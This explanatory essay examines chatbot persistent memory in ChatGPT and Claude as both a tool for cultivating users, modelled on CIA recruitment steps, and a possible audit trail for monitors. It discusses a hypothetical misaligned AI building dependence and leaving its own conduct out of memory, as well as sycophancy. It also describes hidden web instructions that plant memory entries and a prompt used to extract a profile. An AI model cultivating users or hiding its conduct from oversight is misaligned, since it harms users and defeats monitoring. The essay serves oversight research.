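# Persistent Memory in Chatbots: A Means of Cultivating Users and a Record of It

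## What chatbot memory, cultivation and an audit trail are

Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps and uses in later conversations. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, and Replika, an AI companion app, both have it. It spares a user from explaining again who her sister is or why she left her job. It is also a record of what she fears, whom she misses and what she hopes for, stored in a database where somebody could read it.

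How much does persistent memory add to a chatbot's influence over a person? AI safety researchers worry most about a system that builds trust over months in order to use it later. Could a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks an AI's conduct for signs of harm, notice this from the stored text? Answering both questions takes some knowledge of software engineering and of espionage, in which officers have long cultivated people and kept files on them.

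### How memory gets into a conversation

A language model, the program that generates a chatbot's replies, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such models "stateless function approximators". Given an input $x$, the model yields probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the possible continuations $y$, and the next call keeps nothing from this one. The weights $\theta$ are numbers fixed by training, and chatting does not change them. In *Memento and Large Language Models*, Boaz (2023) compared such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories after an attack and relies on notes, Polaroids and tattoos addressed to his future self.

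Even within one conversation, the continuity comes from outside the model. Programmers who build on the Claude models must normally send the whole conversation so far with each new message, according to *Using the Messages API*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic. A feature now in testing stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request. Programmers can also write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves. The model therefore has no memory of its own to check the text it receives against.

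Persistent memory extends this arrangement across conversations. Software stores some text about the user outside the model. When the user opens a new chat, the software adds that text to the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once. The input then consists of the developer's instructions $s$, the memory $m$ and the current conversation $c$. The reply $y$ comes from $p_\theta(y \mid s, m, c)$, with the same $\theta$ for everyone. A long-standing user and a new user who type the same words get different replies because $m$ differs.

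In an invented example, a woman asks in April for help with a letter to her bank and mentions that her father has died and that Sundays are the worst. The software stores the line "User's father died in March. She finds Sundays hard." One Saturday night in June, she opens a new chat and types only that she can't sleep. Without the stored line, the model would probably offer advice about screens and caffeine. With the line and the date in its input, it may instead reply that tomorrow is Sunday, ask whether her father is on her mind, and offer to keep talking, which will feel to her like being remembered.

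Memory entries tend to be short because the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, is limited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which could take in 128,000 tokens of about four characters each. Months of daily conversation exceed that limit, so the system has to select and shorten what it keeps. ChatGPT has done this in more than one way, including notes the user can read and profiles that software compiles in the background.

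Stored text can also reach the window by different routes. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), separates them by when the text enters and what triggers it. For instance, a file of rules may take effect only once the agent works in a particular folder, and an ordinary file enters only if the agent opens it. Someone checking afterwards therefore can't treat an entry in the store as proof that it was in the window when the model gave a particular reply.

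### Cultivation, step by step

Cultivation is the gradual building of trust and dependence so that a person will later act for whoever built it. Intelligence services have a routine for this, which Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides into six steps. A case officer first spots people who could supply information that analysts or policymakers need. The officer then assesses whether a particular person has access to that information, and begins to work out the person's motives, vulnerabilities and suitability. Next, the officer develops the relationship, partly to learn how the person responds to small first requests. The fourth step is to recruit the person, and the fifth is to train and handle them, with meetings to assign tasks and debrief. Finally, the officer passes the source to a colleague or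 breaks off contact.

A chatbot's memory would hardly help with spotting, which would need a search across many users' profiles. A chatbot's users come to it, and the model answering one person should see only that person's entries, as long as the software enforces that boundary.

Memory could add most to assessment. A user may mention a debt in one conversation, a quarrel with a manager in another and a security clearance in a third, and stored entries bring these remarks together. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, call this process "vulnerability accumulation", in which each interaction lets the system, or whoever has access to its memory, refine its picture of where a person is open to influence. The paper is theoretical. It offers propositions for others to test and has no data on how often this happens.

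In the development phase, Burkett's officer moves from "associate" to "friend", "sounding board" and "confidant", until the person believes that perhaps nobody else understands him. The officer uses ordinary means, such as flattery, shared interests and help with some small need the person has revealed. A chatbot could do most of that in a single conversation, but without memory it would have to start over the next day unless the user retold the story or reopened the old chat. Burkett also stresses consistency. Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory finds the next request easier to grant, because refusing would clash with what he has already done. To exploit this tendency, an AI would need a record of what the user had agreed to.

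Burkett advises officers to make the pitch by presenting a fleeting chance to act on beliefs and goals the person has already voiced, which again requires a record of them. He also tells of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. By Cherkashin's account, Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source inside the Soviet Union. Cherkashin used Ames's fear without threatening him and needed only one meeting, so this kind of influence doesn't require stored knowledge. Stored knowledge would, however, make it possible to also use fears that the person voiced months earlier and has since forgotten mentioning.

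Handling an agent requires a running record of tasks set and results received. Intelligence services find it awkward to transfer an agent to a new officer because the bond is personal. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a declassified CIA article, Begoum advises a service that inherits a case to learn as much as it can about the case's history. The equivalent for a chatbot is the replacement of one model by the next, which could go much more smoothly because the memory entries are stored outside the model and the new model can receive them unchanged.

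*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, matches AI to the same recruitment cycle. It foresees software that recalls past conversations word for word and keeps up friendly small talk for months, with dozens of people at once, until it has established trust. The study is about tools that an intelligence agency would run, and it reports no observed case. It is also inconsistent about how far software could go, because it maintains elsewhere that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country.

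### The two uses of a case file

Burkett notes that for every hour on the street, a case officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing the next one and evaluating cases. The resulting file helps the officer manage the source. It also lets superiors check on the officer, and some countries' laws dictate its contents for that purpose.

In Britain, *The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Source Records) Regulations 2000* require public authorities to record when and how they recruited a source, who has handled the source and when, the tasks and demands they made, every contact, and, for sources who are not undercover officers, every payment or reward given or offered. Much of this record concerns the handlers' own conduct. Under the government's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice*, from December 2022, a handler deals with the source day to day and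 writes down what the source supplies, a controller supervises the handler, and a different officer must authorise the operation. One person must be responsible for the record at all times, and inspectors from an outside commissioner's office can examine how the authority has behaved.

These layers exist because handlers can falsify files. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in Boston used two gang leaders, James "Whitey" Bulger and Stephen Flemmi, as informants for years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) recounts that a federal judge heard evidence that agent John Connolly and a supervisor, John Morris, had grown close to the two men, filed false reports of information supposedly from them, and ignored evidence that they were extorting others. Flemmi's handler had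 over 40 contacts with him during three years when Flemmi was, on paper, no longer an informant. Connolly went to prison. The FBI had a file on Bulger and Flemmi throughout, but it was written by the same agents whose misconduct it should have revealed.

A chatbot's memory resembles the half of the case file that helps the officer. The line about the father and the Sundays would help anyone who wanted to manage the woman in the example, but it would not show a supervisor how the chatbot had treated her.

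### Four tests for an audit trail

An audit trail is a record complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what and when. Four tests determine how close a chatbot's stored record comes to being an audit trail.

1. Does the record cover the AI's conduct as well as the user's traits? A list of facts about a person fails, however long it is. The British regulations give an idea of what passing would take: contacts, requests, and anything the AI offered in return.

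2. Is the record's author independent of the AI under scrutiny? A model that writes the memory entries about its own conversations is in Connolly's position, and one with something to hide could leave it out. In an imagined scene in the SCSP study, the software prompts an officer during a meeting with a potential source, then drafts the contact report, which the officer revises and approves. Human approval helps, but the officer starts from the software's account of events in which the software took part.

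3. Does the record preserve earlier versions? Suppose that by September the entry reads "User spends Sundays talking with the assistant", and that software has overwritten the April line. A monitor with both versions could see a dependence growing, whereas the latest one alone reads like a harmless preference.

4. Does each entry point back to its source? "User distrusts her sister" might be the woman's own words or the model's guess. It might also be an idea that the chatbot put forward and she came to accept. Only a link to the transcript, the full text of what user and AI said to each other, can settle which.

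Tests 3 and 4 resemble questions in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents store information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* asks whether each stored item can be revised or rolled back, and which source, timestamp and transformation produced it. It warns that condensing old records can delete an exact date or identifier that someone later needs, even though the summary still scores well on general tests of recall. The 435 works coded for the survey focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. The survey describes rollback as the rarest capability. It mostly covers agents that do tasks, but companion and assistant chatbots have the same gaps.

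Passing the tests has drawbacks, some of which fall on the user. Dorri and Zwick argue that people can forgive and reinvent themselves partly because both sides of a relationship forget, and they want AI systems to forget by design. A record that keeps every version and links each entry to a transcript prevents this forgetting and gives whoever holds it more power over the user. There is a similar conflict in the British code on human sources. Authorities are to keep authorisation records for at least five years and, under the same passage, to weigh their duty of care to the source and the law on data deletion. Dorri and Zwick also call for independent audits and for giving users access to their own records, so their position allows oversight, though probably not indefinite storage of everything.

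### Three situations that can look alike

A monitor might find this entry in a chatbot's memory: "User feels nobody at home understands her and finds it a relief to talk here." It could come from a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend and is preparing to use her as a case officer would. It could equally come from a chatbot that a company has tuned for engagement, which draws on her loneliness because lonely people stay longer. Or the model may be sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their own good, and the memory records what she likes to hear.

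Chatbot sycophancy is well established. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of it in April 2025, and some users have become dependent on chatbots or developed delusions during long exchanges with them. The evidence that companies deliberately tuned products to foster such dependence consists largely of allegations in lawsuits, which the companies contest. No public case shows a deployed chatbot cultivating a user for a strategic aim of its own.

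Distinguishing sycophancy, engagement tuning and strategic cultivation would require comparing a chatbot's behaviour across many users and over time. A sycophantic model should flatter a student as readily as a defence official. A model tuned for engagement should try harder to keep users when they are about to log off or cancel a subscription. An AI engaged in strategic cultivation would follow something like Burkett's steps. It would take an unusual interest in people with access to something valuable, ask them for small favours and later cite those favours, and at some point give them a task. The task would be the most telling sign, but a list of facts about the user would omit it because it would appear in the AI's own messages.

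## ChatGPT's memory from saved notes to automatic profiles

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of facts about the user. OpenAI has rebuilt it twice, each time moving more of the work of writing memories from the conversation to software that runs in the background. Users can now correct more of what ChatGPT holds about them than they could in 2025, but they no longer see the stored text.

### Saved memories, 2024

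OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024 and launched it that April. According to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. If a parent mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, for example, ChatGPT might later suggest a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. But ChatGPT picked up details by itself only to a limited extent. In *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the 2026 system, OpenAI concedes that saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip.

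The model wrote the entries during a conversation, using a tool named "bio". ChatGPT's software then put them, numbered and dated, into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this process in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. One of his examples, dated 2 May 2025, records that the user likes ice cream and cookies. Rehberger also warned that outsiders could add entries by hiding instructions in a web page or document. If ChatGPT read them, the instructions could trigger the tool without the user's consent.

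Users could view this whole list in the settings and delete any or all entries. From September 2024, a "Memory updated" notice appeared when ChatGPT had added something. OpenAI did not tie entries to particular conversations, so deleting a chat left its memories in place. The company said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked.

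### Chat history and the first "dreaming", April 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on paying users' past chats as well as their saved memories. Free users got a lighter version in June. The change relied on the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that goes through many conversations and compiles what might be useful later, without the user having to ask. Saved memories remained available. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, they stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful.

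The settings page had a switch for each kind of memory. Users could browse the list of saved memories, but they could only turn the chat history memory on or off.

The programmer Simon Willison encountered the new feature by accident. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He also had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph had been taken, because he realised it could get his home town from earlier chats.

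He then used a prompt that had been going around online, which asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings, complete and verbatim. The reply was a profile of Willison that the settings page did not show:

- The section on response preferences described someone who likes a playful tone but expects practical content, and who often asks for figures to be recalculated or checked against other sources.
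- Highlights of past topics ran to whole paragraphs on his programming interests and his calculations of AI's energy use.
- "Helpful User Insights" had his home town, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, with the months in which each had come up.
- The metadata covered his device, the age of his account, how many days he had been active and how long his conversations tended to be. It also rated his recent messages: of the last 121, it counted 30 as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

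The profiles in Rehberger's accounts also had a section covering roughly the 40 latest chats. It was the part of the profile closest to a transcript, giving each chat's time, a summary of a few words and every message the user had typed, but it left out all of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger guessed that including them would have taken too much space and made manipulation and errors more likely.

Both men relied on a language model to print its own input, and models sometimes invent text. Embrace The Red reports that the model mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never took place and sometimes copied lines from one section into another. Some of the metadata in Willison's profile can't be right either, because it lists him as active on eight of the last seven days. But Rehberger got the same structure from two accounts, and Willison recognised himself in the details, so their general account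 is probably accurate.

The profile was part of the model's input whenever a new chat began. ChatGPT did not appear to search old conversations at that time. Rehberger asked three times about specific one-off chats from about a year earlier, and it did not find them. In the notation above, $m$ consisted of the saved list, the profile and the recent messages, and the user could inspect only the saved list.

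Willison missed the control the earlier design had given him. He could turn the new feature off, or archive a silly conversation to keep it from affecting later ones, but he could not open the profile and delete a line.

### The dreaming-based system of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to replace this combination with a single system built on dreaming, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended it to more countries and plans. Users can return to the old list in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026).

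Background software now writes ChatGPT's memory and decides which details matter most. It also draws on more sources than before. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users see a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a bulleted list.

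OpenAI compared the three designs on prompts that ChatGPT could answer well only by using stored information about the user. The Decoder reports success rates for recalling facts of 41.5% for the 2024 design, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose right answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These figures measure how well ChatGPT's replies use what it has stored, so deleting every earlier version of the profile would not lower them.

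Dreaming differs most from note-taking on time-sensitive questions. In OpenAI's example, the software revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In a demonstration from the same post, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway restaurants that are still open. ChatGPT recommends all-night places in Singapore when it has the stale entry, and ones near the user's home when it has the revised entry.

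A reviewer loses little in this case, because the new sentence still gives the place and the month, but would lose more in other revisions. Thurrott (2026) quotes an OpenAI FAQ on how saved memories could contradict each other, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The first line gets in the way when a chatbot is planning this week's exercise, but somebody reconstructing the user's year would want both, with their dates, because together they show that something happened in between. Dreaming would probably treat the invented entries about the woman's Sundays the same way, keeping the September line and dropping the April one.

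The transcripts could supply much of this history if the user has kept them, but they don't contain the profile as it stood on a given date. Willison's sign came from text that was neither in the conversation nor on the settings page. To explain a troubling reply from last October, a reviewer would need the memory the model received then, and the profile may have changed many times since.

### A summary of the memory, not the memory

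With the 2026 system, OpenAI also introduced the memory summary, a page where users can read an overview of what ChatGPT has stored about them, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up or avoid. This is a real improvement on the hidden profile of 2025, although the summary is still a shortened version of the synthesised memory.

Let $M_t$ be the synthesised memory on day $t$. The user sees $v_t = g(M_t)$, where $g$ is the process that produces the summary. The model receives $m_t = r(M_t, H_t, c)$, where $H_t$ is the other material ChatGPT can use, such as old chats and files, and $r$ selects what seems relevant to the current conversation $c$. OpenAI describes $g$ and $r$ only in general terms. Because $g$ drops details, different memories can yield the same summary, so the memory may have changed even if the summary hasn't. Readers also can't tell from $v_t$ what $r$ selected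 for any one reply.

OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that come from sources the page doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". The help page does not define "unsuitable". It might well include a private fear or a bereavement, which are the details a monitor looking for cultivation would most want to see.

OpenAI suggests that users who want to know more ask ChatGPT. This may work well enough for checking a camera model, but a user who suspects the chatbot of manipulating her would be relying on that same chatbot for the answer.

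Sources is a more useful feature for a reviewer. It is a list that can appear under a reply, showing the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped to personalise it, and the user can open each item to check. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. It also removes the list from conversations shared by link, so a friend who receives a worrying chat this way cannot see this evidence of what memory contributed.

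### What deletion and private modes leave behind

OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something completely to clear the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. A saved memory and the chat it came from must be deleted separately. Selecting "Don't mention this again" in the summary reduces future references to a subject but does not delete the source. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on.

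Most of OpenAI's deletion deadlines are 30 days. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user of the two-switch version turns off chat history, OpenAI schedules the information it drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Chats stay until the user deletes them or a workplace's retention policy removes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from the account and removed identifying details, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI restated the 30-day rule and the legal exception when it responded to a court order over user data in its dispute with the New York Times.

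Reviewers who start some months after a user has deleted everything may therefore find nothing. If the user deleted only the chats, they may find saved memories but no conversations to check them against.

Temporary chats leave even less behind. When they launched in 2024, they did not use memory at all. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user chooses before the first message whether to personalise the chat with existing memories. Even a personalised chat adds nothing to those memories, and it stays out of the chat history unless the user saves it, which turns it into a regular chat. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Even with personalisation off, a separate OpenAI safety system can still use earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

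Since August 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to give a project, which is a folder of related chats and files, project-only memory that closes it off from the rest of the account. Chats inside the project can refer to one another, but not to saved memories or conversations elsewhere, and chats outside can't refer to anything inside. Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, welcomed this as what he had asked for in May. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* adds that users can change the setting later, except in shared projects, which are always closed off. Users cannot see a list of what a project remembers. A reviewer therefore can't judge a closed project from a clean memory summary and has to read its chats to find out what happened there.

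### The designs against the four tests

| Test | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories and chat history (2025) | Dreaming-based memory (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI's conduct | No. Entries describe the user. | No. Even the log of recent chats left out ChatGPT's replies. | No. The profile describes the user's life, preferences and projects. |
| Independent author | No. The model wrote entries during the chat. | In part. A background process compiled the profile. | In part, for the same reason. |
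| Keeps earlier versions | In part. Dated entries stayed until someone deleted them. | Only for the saved list. | No. The software revises the profile as things change. |
| Points to the source | No. Entries had a date but no link to a chat. | No. Some entries named the months in which a topic came up. | In part. Sources appear under some replies. |

Half marks for independence is a generous score for the background process. It is more independent than the FBI agent John Connolly, who wrote reports on his own informants, because it has no stake in any particular conversation. But OpenAI runs it and describes it as a way for ChatGPT to curate its own memories. The conversations may also have changed the user's views, so even an accurate record would include an opinion that the chatbot had planted.

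The oldest design, the saved list, preserves earlier versions best, partly by accident. It kept stale entries because nothing cleared them out, which is the fault that dreaming was meant to fix. OpenAI now offers a version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms, but mentions no equivalent for the synthesised profile. Adding one would not have to make the chatbot less useful, since the model could still receive only the latest version while OpenAI stored the earlier ones for review.

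### Claude's editable topics

Anthropic has moved Claude's memory in the opposite direction. The version it launched for workplaces in September 2025 summarised the user's chats and updated the summary every 24 hours. On 25 August 2026 (Anthropic release notes, 2026), the company introduced short files, each on one topic, which Claude writes during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can read, edit or delete each file. A few organisations still have the old summary.

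Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* promises users that they can see exactly what Claude remembers, whereas OpenAI shows them the highlights. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and then shows a notice each time it saves something about them. It never stores certain information, including criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI warns on ChatGPT's help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Claude's default would keep out some of the material a case officer would most want, but not all of it, since Claude does remember the people in a user's life.

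Claude's memory has much the same gaps when used as an audit trail. Claude writes the memory files about its own conversations, and the files outlast those chats. On business plans, Anthropic logs some administrators' actions but not a member's individual memory edits. However, data exports include memory, so anyone who exported an account every month could compare the versions.

Before extending memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, Anthropic tested whether the feature could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, make Claude too accommodating, or help users get around its safeguards. These concerns are close to the worries about sycophancy and dependence. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* reports that the tests showed areas where Claude's responses needed work, and that the company adjusted how memory functions as a result. It gives no figures or examples, so a reader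 can't tell how often memory made Claude's behaviour worse, or by how much. The tests also date from ten months before Anthropic replaced the daily summary with topic files.

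## A study of 2,050 stored ChatGPT memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about real users. All are saved memories of the older kind, which the model wrote with its "bio" tool. The researchers also had the conversations, so they could compare the entries with what users had written.

### From an entry back to the message

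The data came from 80 people who had used their legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT history and donated it. They were among 300 donors whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through the survey platform Prolific and paid $5 each for their conversations. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the full group averaged about 461 conversations each.

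The 80 participants were heavy users who were willing to let researchers read their chats. Of these, 58 were men, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. People intensely attached to a chatbot or in crisis may well not have volunteered. The percentages below therefore may not hold for ChatGPT users in general.

ChatGPT's data export linked each message to its "parent", the message before it. Dash and colleagues searched for the confirmations that the bio tool returned after saving an entry. They followed the links from each confirmation back to the message in which ChatGPT had called the tool, which contained the entry's text, and then to the user's message just before that. They found entries for 65 of the 80 donors, in 1,058 conversations with 22,971 turns. A turn is one user message with ChatGPT's reply, so even in these conversations only about one turn in eleven led to an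 entry.

The export therefore linked entries to their conversations, which the settings page did not. If the user had kept the chat, a reviewer could read the exchange that led to an entry such as "User distrusts her sister", including what ChatGPT had written beforehand.

### What the entries contained

ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found that only 84 entries, from 25 people, came from messages containing them. This method would miss requests worded differently. The terms they list are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mostly in other languages. But the error is probably small. In a study of a different group of users, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) allowed for misspellings and for Portuguese, Hindi and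 Urdu, and still put the automatic share at 95%.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the content of the entries. They took their definitions of personal data from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives extra protection to data about subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

| Type of content | Share of entries | Share of participants with at least one such entry |
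|---|---|---|
| Any personal data, such as a name | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data | 7% | 54% |
| Health information | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

The personal data figures are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) overstates the findings by describing the 28% as sensitive data, since a first name is enough to put an entry in that group. The figure for specially protected data is 7%. Even so, about a third of the participants had health information in memory, which OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to save only on request.

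GPT-4o's labels for psychological content matched the researchers' much better, at 93%, but the category is broad. It includes "desires", which cover preferences as well as hopes and goals. A note that somebody likes short answers would therefore count as psychological, as would the entry "UserName has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions."

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger set of 12,112 entries from 766 users and found that about 65% were mundane, such as notes on a coding project or a preferred format. Someone trying to exploit such a list would find a few useful entries among many mundane ones.

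### One entry in the hands of an exploiter and a monitor

One of the entries that Dash and colleagues print begins "User relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT". The stated reasons are that the user can't easily reach their doctors and has money problems.

Such a note would be useful to a case officer because it covers much of what Burkett's assessment step is meant to find out, namely whom the person trusts, what they lack and why nobody else is advising them. An AI cultivating the user could use the note to decide what to offer, such as free medical advice at any hour. The AI would also have a reason to keep the user away from clinics, because a good doctor might end the user's dependence on it.

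A monitor could take the same line as a warning that somebody is using a chatbot in place of medical care. The next step would be to read the conversations to see how ChatGPT had responded. It might have urged the user to see a doctor and listed free clinics, or told them they were better off asking ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the entry and attributed the reliance to doctors and money, so nobody reading the entry alone would suspect ChatGPT of encouraging it.

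The note also has an innocent use. When the input includes it, the model can suggest a low-cost clinic without the user having to explain their finances again, so the note's presence in memory is not evidence of bad intent.

A program can search for such entries across many users. Garimella used GPT-5 to read the combined memories of each of the 577 people who had at least three. It classified 46 of them, or 8%, as relying on ChatGPT for mental-health support to the point of dependence. This could be an easy way to choose whose conversations to look at more closely. But Garimella calls the work a first pass, done in a few hours, and doesn't report checking those 46 cases against the conversations.

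Dash and colleagues would prefer that fewer such facts reached memory, so they built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new versions more private. The tool would hide the information from an exploiter, but it would also hide from a monitor both the information and any sign in the conversation that the person needed help.

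### Accuracy and completeness

A record is accurate if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains what matters. Let $M$ be the stored entries, $T$ everything true about the user, and $G$ the part of $T$ that a reviewer would need. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

A memory whose only entry is "User has a sister" is 100% accurate if the user has one, but its completeness could be close to zero if the user's father has just died and she talks to the chatbot every night.

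Dash and colleagues tested something close to accuracy, starting with word overlap, the share of an entry's words that also appear in a comparison text. The average was 47% when they used only the message that triggered the entry, and 84% when they used the user's full history. The paper's summary describes the second result as 84% of memories being grounded in what users wrote, which is easy to misread as 84% of entries being true. A longer text offers more chances to match common words, and the full history also included earlier memory entries, so if ChatGPT had saved the same mistake twice, the second copy would have matched the first. When they compared meaning instead of exact words, they also found the entries reasonably close to what users had written, with average similarity scores of at least 0.51.

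A better test used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time. Some low-rated entries were probably true, because ChatGPT had taken a name from an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

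Most entries, then, were faithful to what users had typed. But the judge's input included the user's messages and earlier entries without ChatGPT's replies, so the judge could not detect whether ChatGPT had suggested an idea first.

These tests also did not look for missing entries, which would have required $G$, a list of what ChatGPT should have saved. GPT-4o did find personal details in 12,784 further messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. This gives some idea of how much ChatGPT left out, although many of those messages may have repeated facts it had already saved.

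Dash and colleagues also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and had them write an entry for each message, whether or not ChatGPT had saved one. They then scored how much each set of notes added to the other, from 0 for nothing new to 1 for entirely new. The models' notes scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT's scored only about 0.1 against theirs. ChatGPT had left out a lot, but the score doesn't measure how important the missing information was.

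Tests with invented users can measure completeness directly, because the researchers decide beforehand what is true. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) did this for several memory systems that programmers can add to chatbots. One of them, Mem0, scored 86% for correctness on the entries that matched something it should have stored, but it stored only 43% of what it should have. All but one of the systems that the study could score this way stored less than 60%. The exception, MemOS, comes from a company where several of the paper's authors work. The study did not include ChatGPT.

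In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT on free accounts in June and July 2026. They created two fictional people with 83 known attributes each and revealed these in ordinary chats, for instance while asking for help with a task. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory. The memory list that users can see showed 39.8% of the attributes. Asking ChatGPT about the attributes one by one revealed a further 31.3 percentage points, so ChatGPT could still use much that the list left out.

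The visible list contained no passport or social security numbers after these ordinary chats, and few users would want them there. But if the list doesn't mention something, a reviewer can't assume it didn't happen.

### Lasting wishes and passing feelings

Among the psychological entries in Dash and colleagues' study, 73% contained a desire, 16% an intention and 14% an emotion; an entry could contain more than one. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting things, such as goals and plans, over passing states of mind. This fits OpenAI's policy of not saving short-lived details. But they didn't count how often the donors expressed emotions in the chats themselves, so some of the difference may come from what people talked about. The study's broad definition of a desire also increases the difference.

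A list of lasting traits is poorly suited to spotting a crisis, because it describes how somebody normally is, and a crisis usually shows as a change from that. One entry reads "The user has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life." This could describe a man planning to take up running or one close to despair. To tell which, a monitor would need to know what he wrote that evening and whether he had written anything like it the week before.

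Even when a memory system saves the event, it may lose the timing. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that Mem0 tended to keep the description in a message and drop the date or time phrase. "I stopped sleeping after the funeral last week" could then become a note that the user sleeps badly.

An old label can also lead a chatbot to miss a new problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm caused by memory, includes a user with a record of anxiety who now hardly sleeps, doesn't feel tired, talks very fast and then crashes. These can be signs of mania, which needs different treatment. In the example of a bad reply, the assistant offers more of the anxiety coping strategies it has been suggesting.

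Cultivation depends much more on lasting facts about a person. The pitch Burkett describes relies on the person's own goals, which ChatGPT saved most readily. The saved list would therefore probably be more useful to a patient manipulator than to someone watching for an emergency. It might still help a monitor looking for slow changes, since growing reliance on a chatbot is a lasting trait.

### Health information in four more countries

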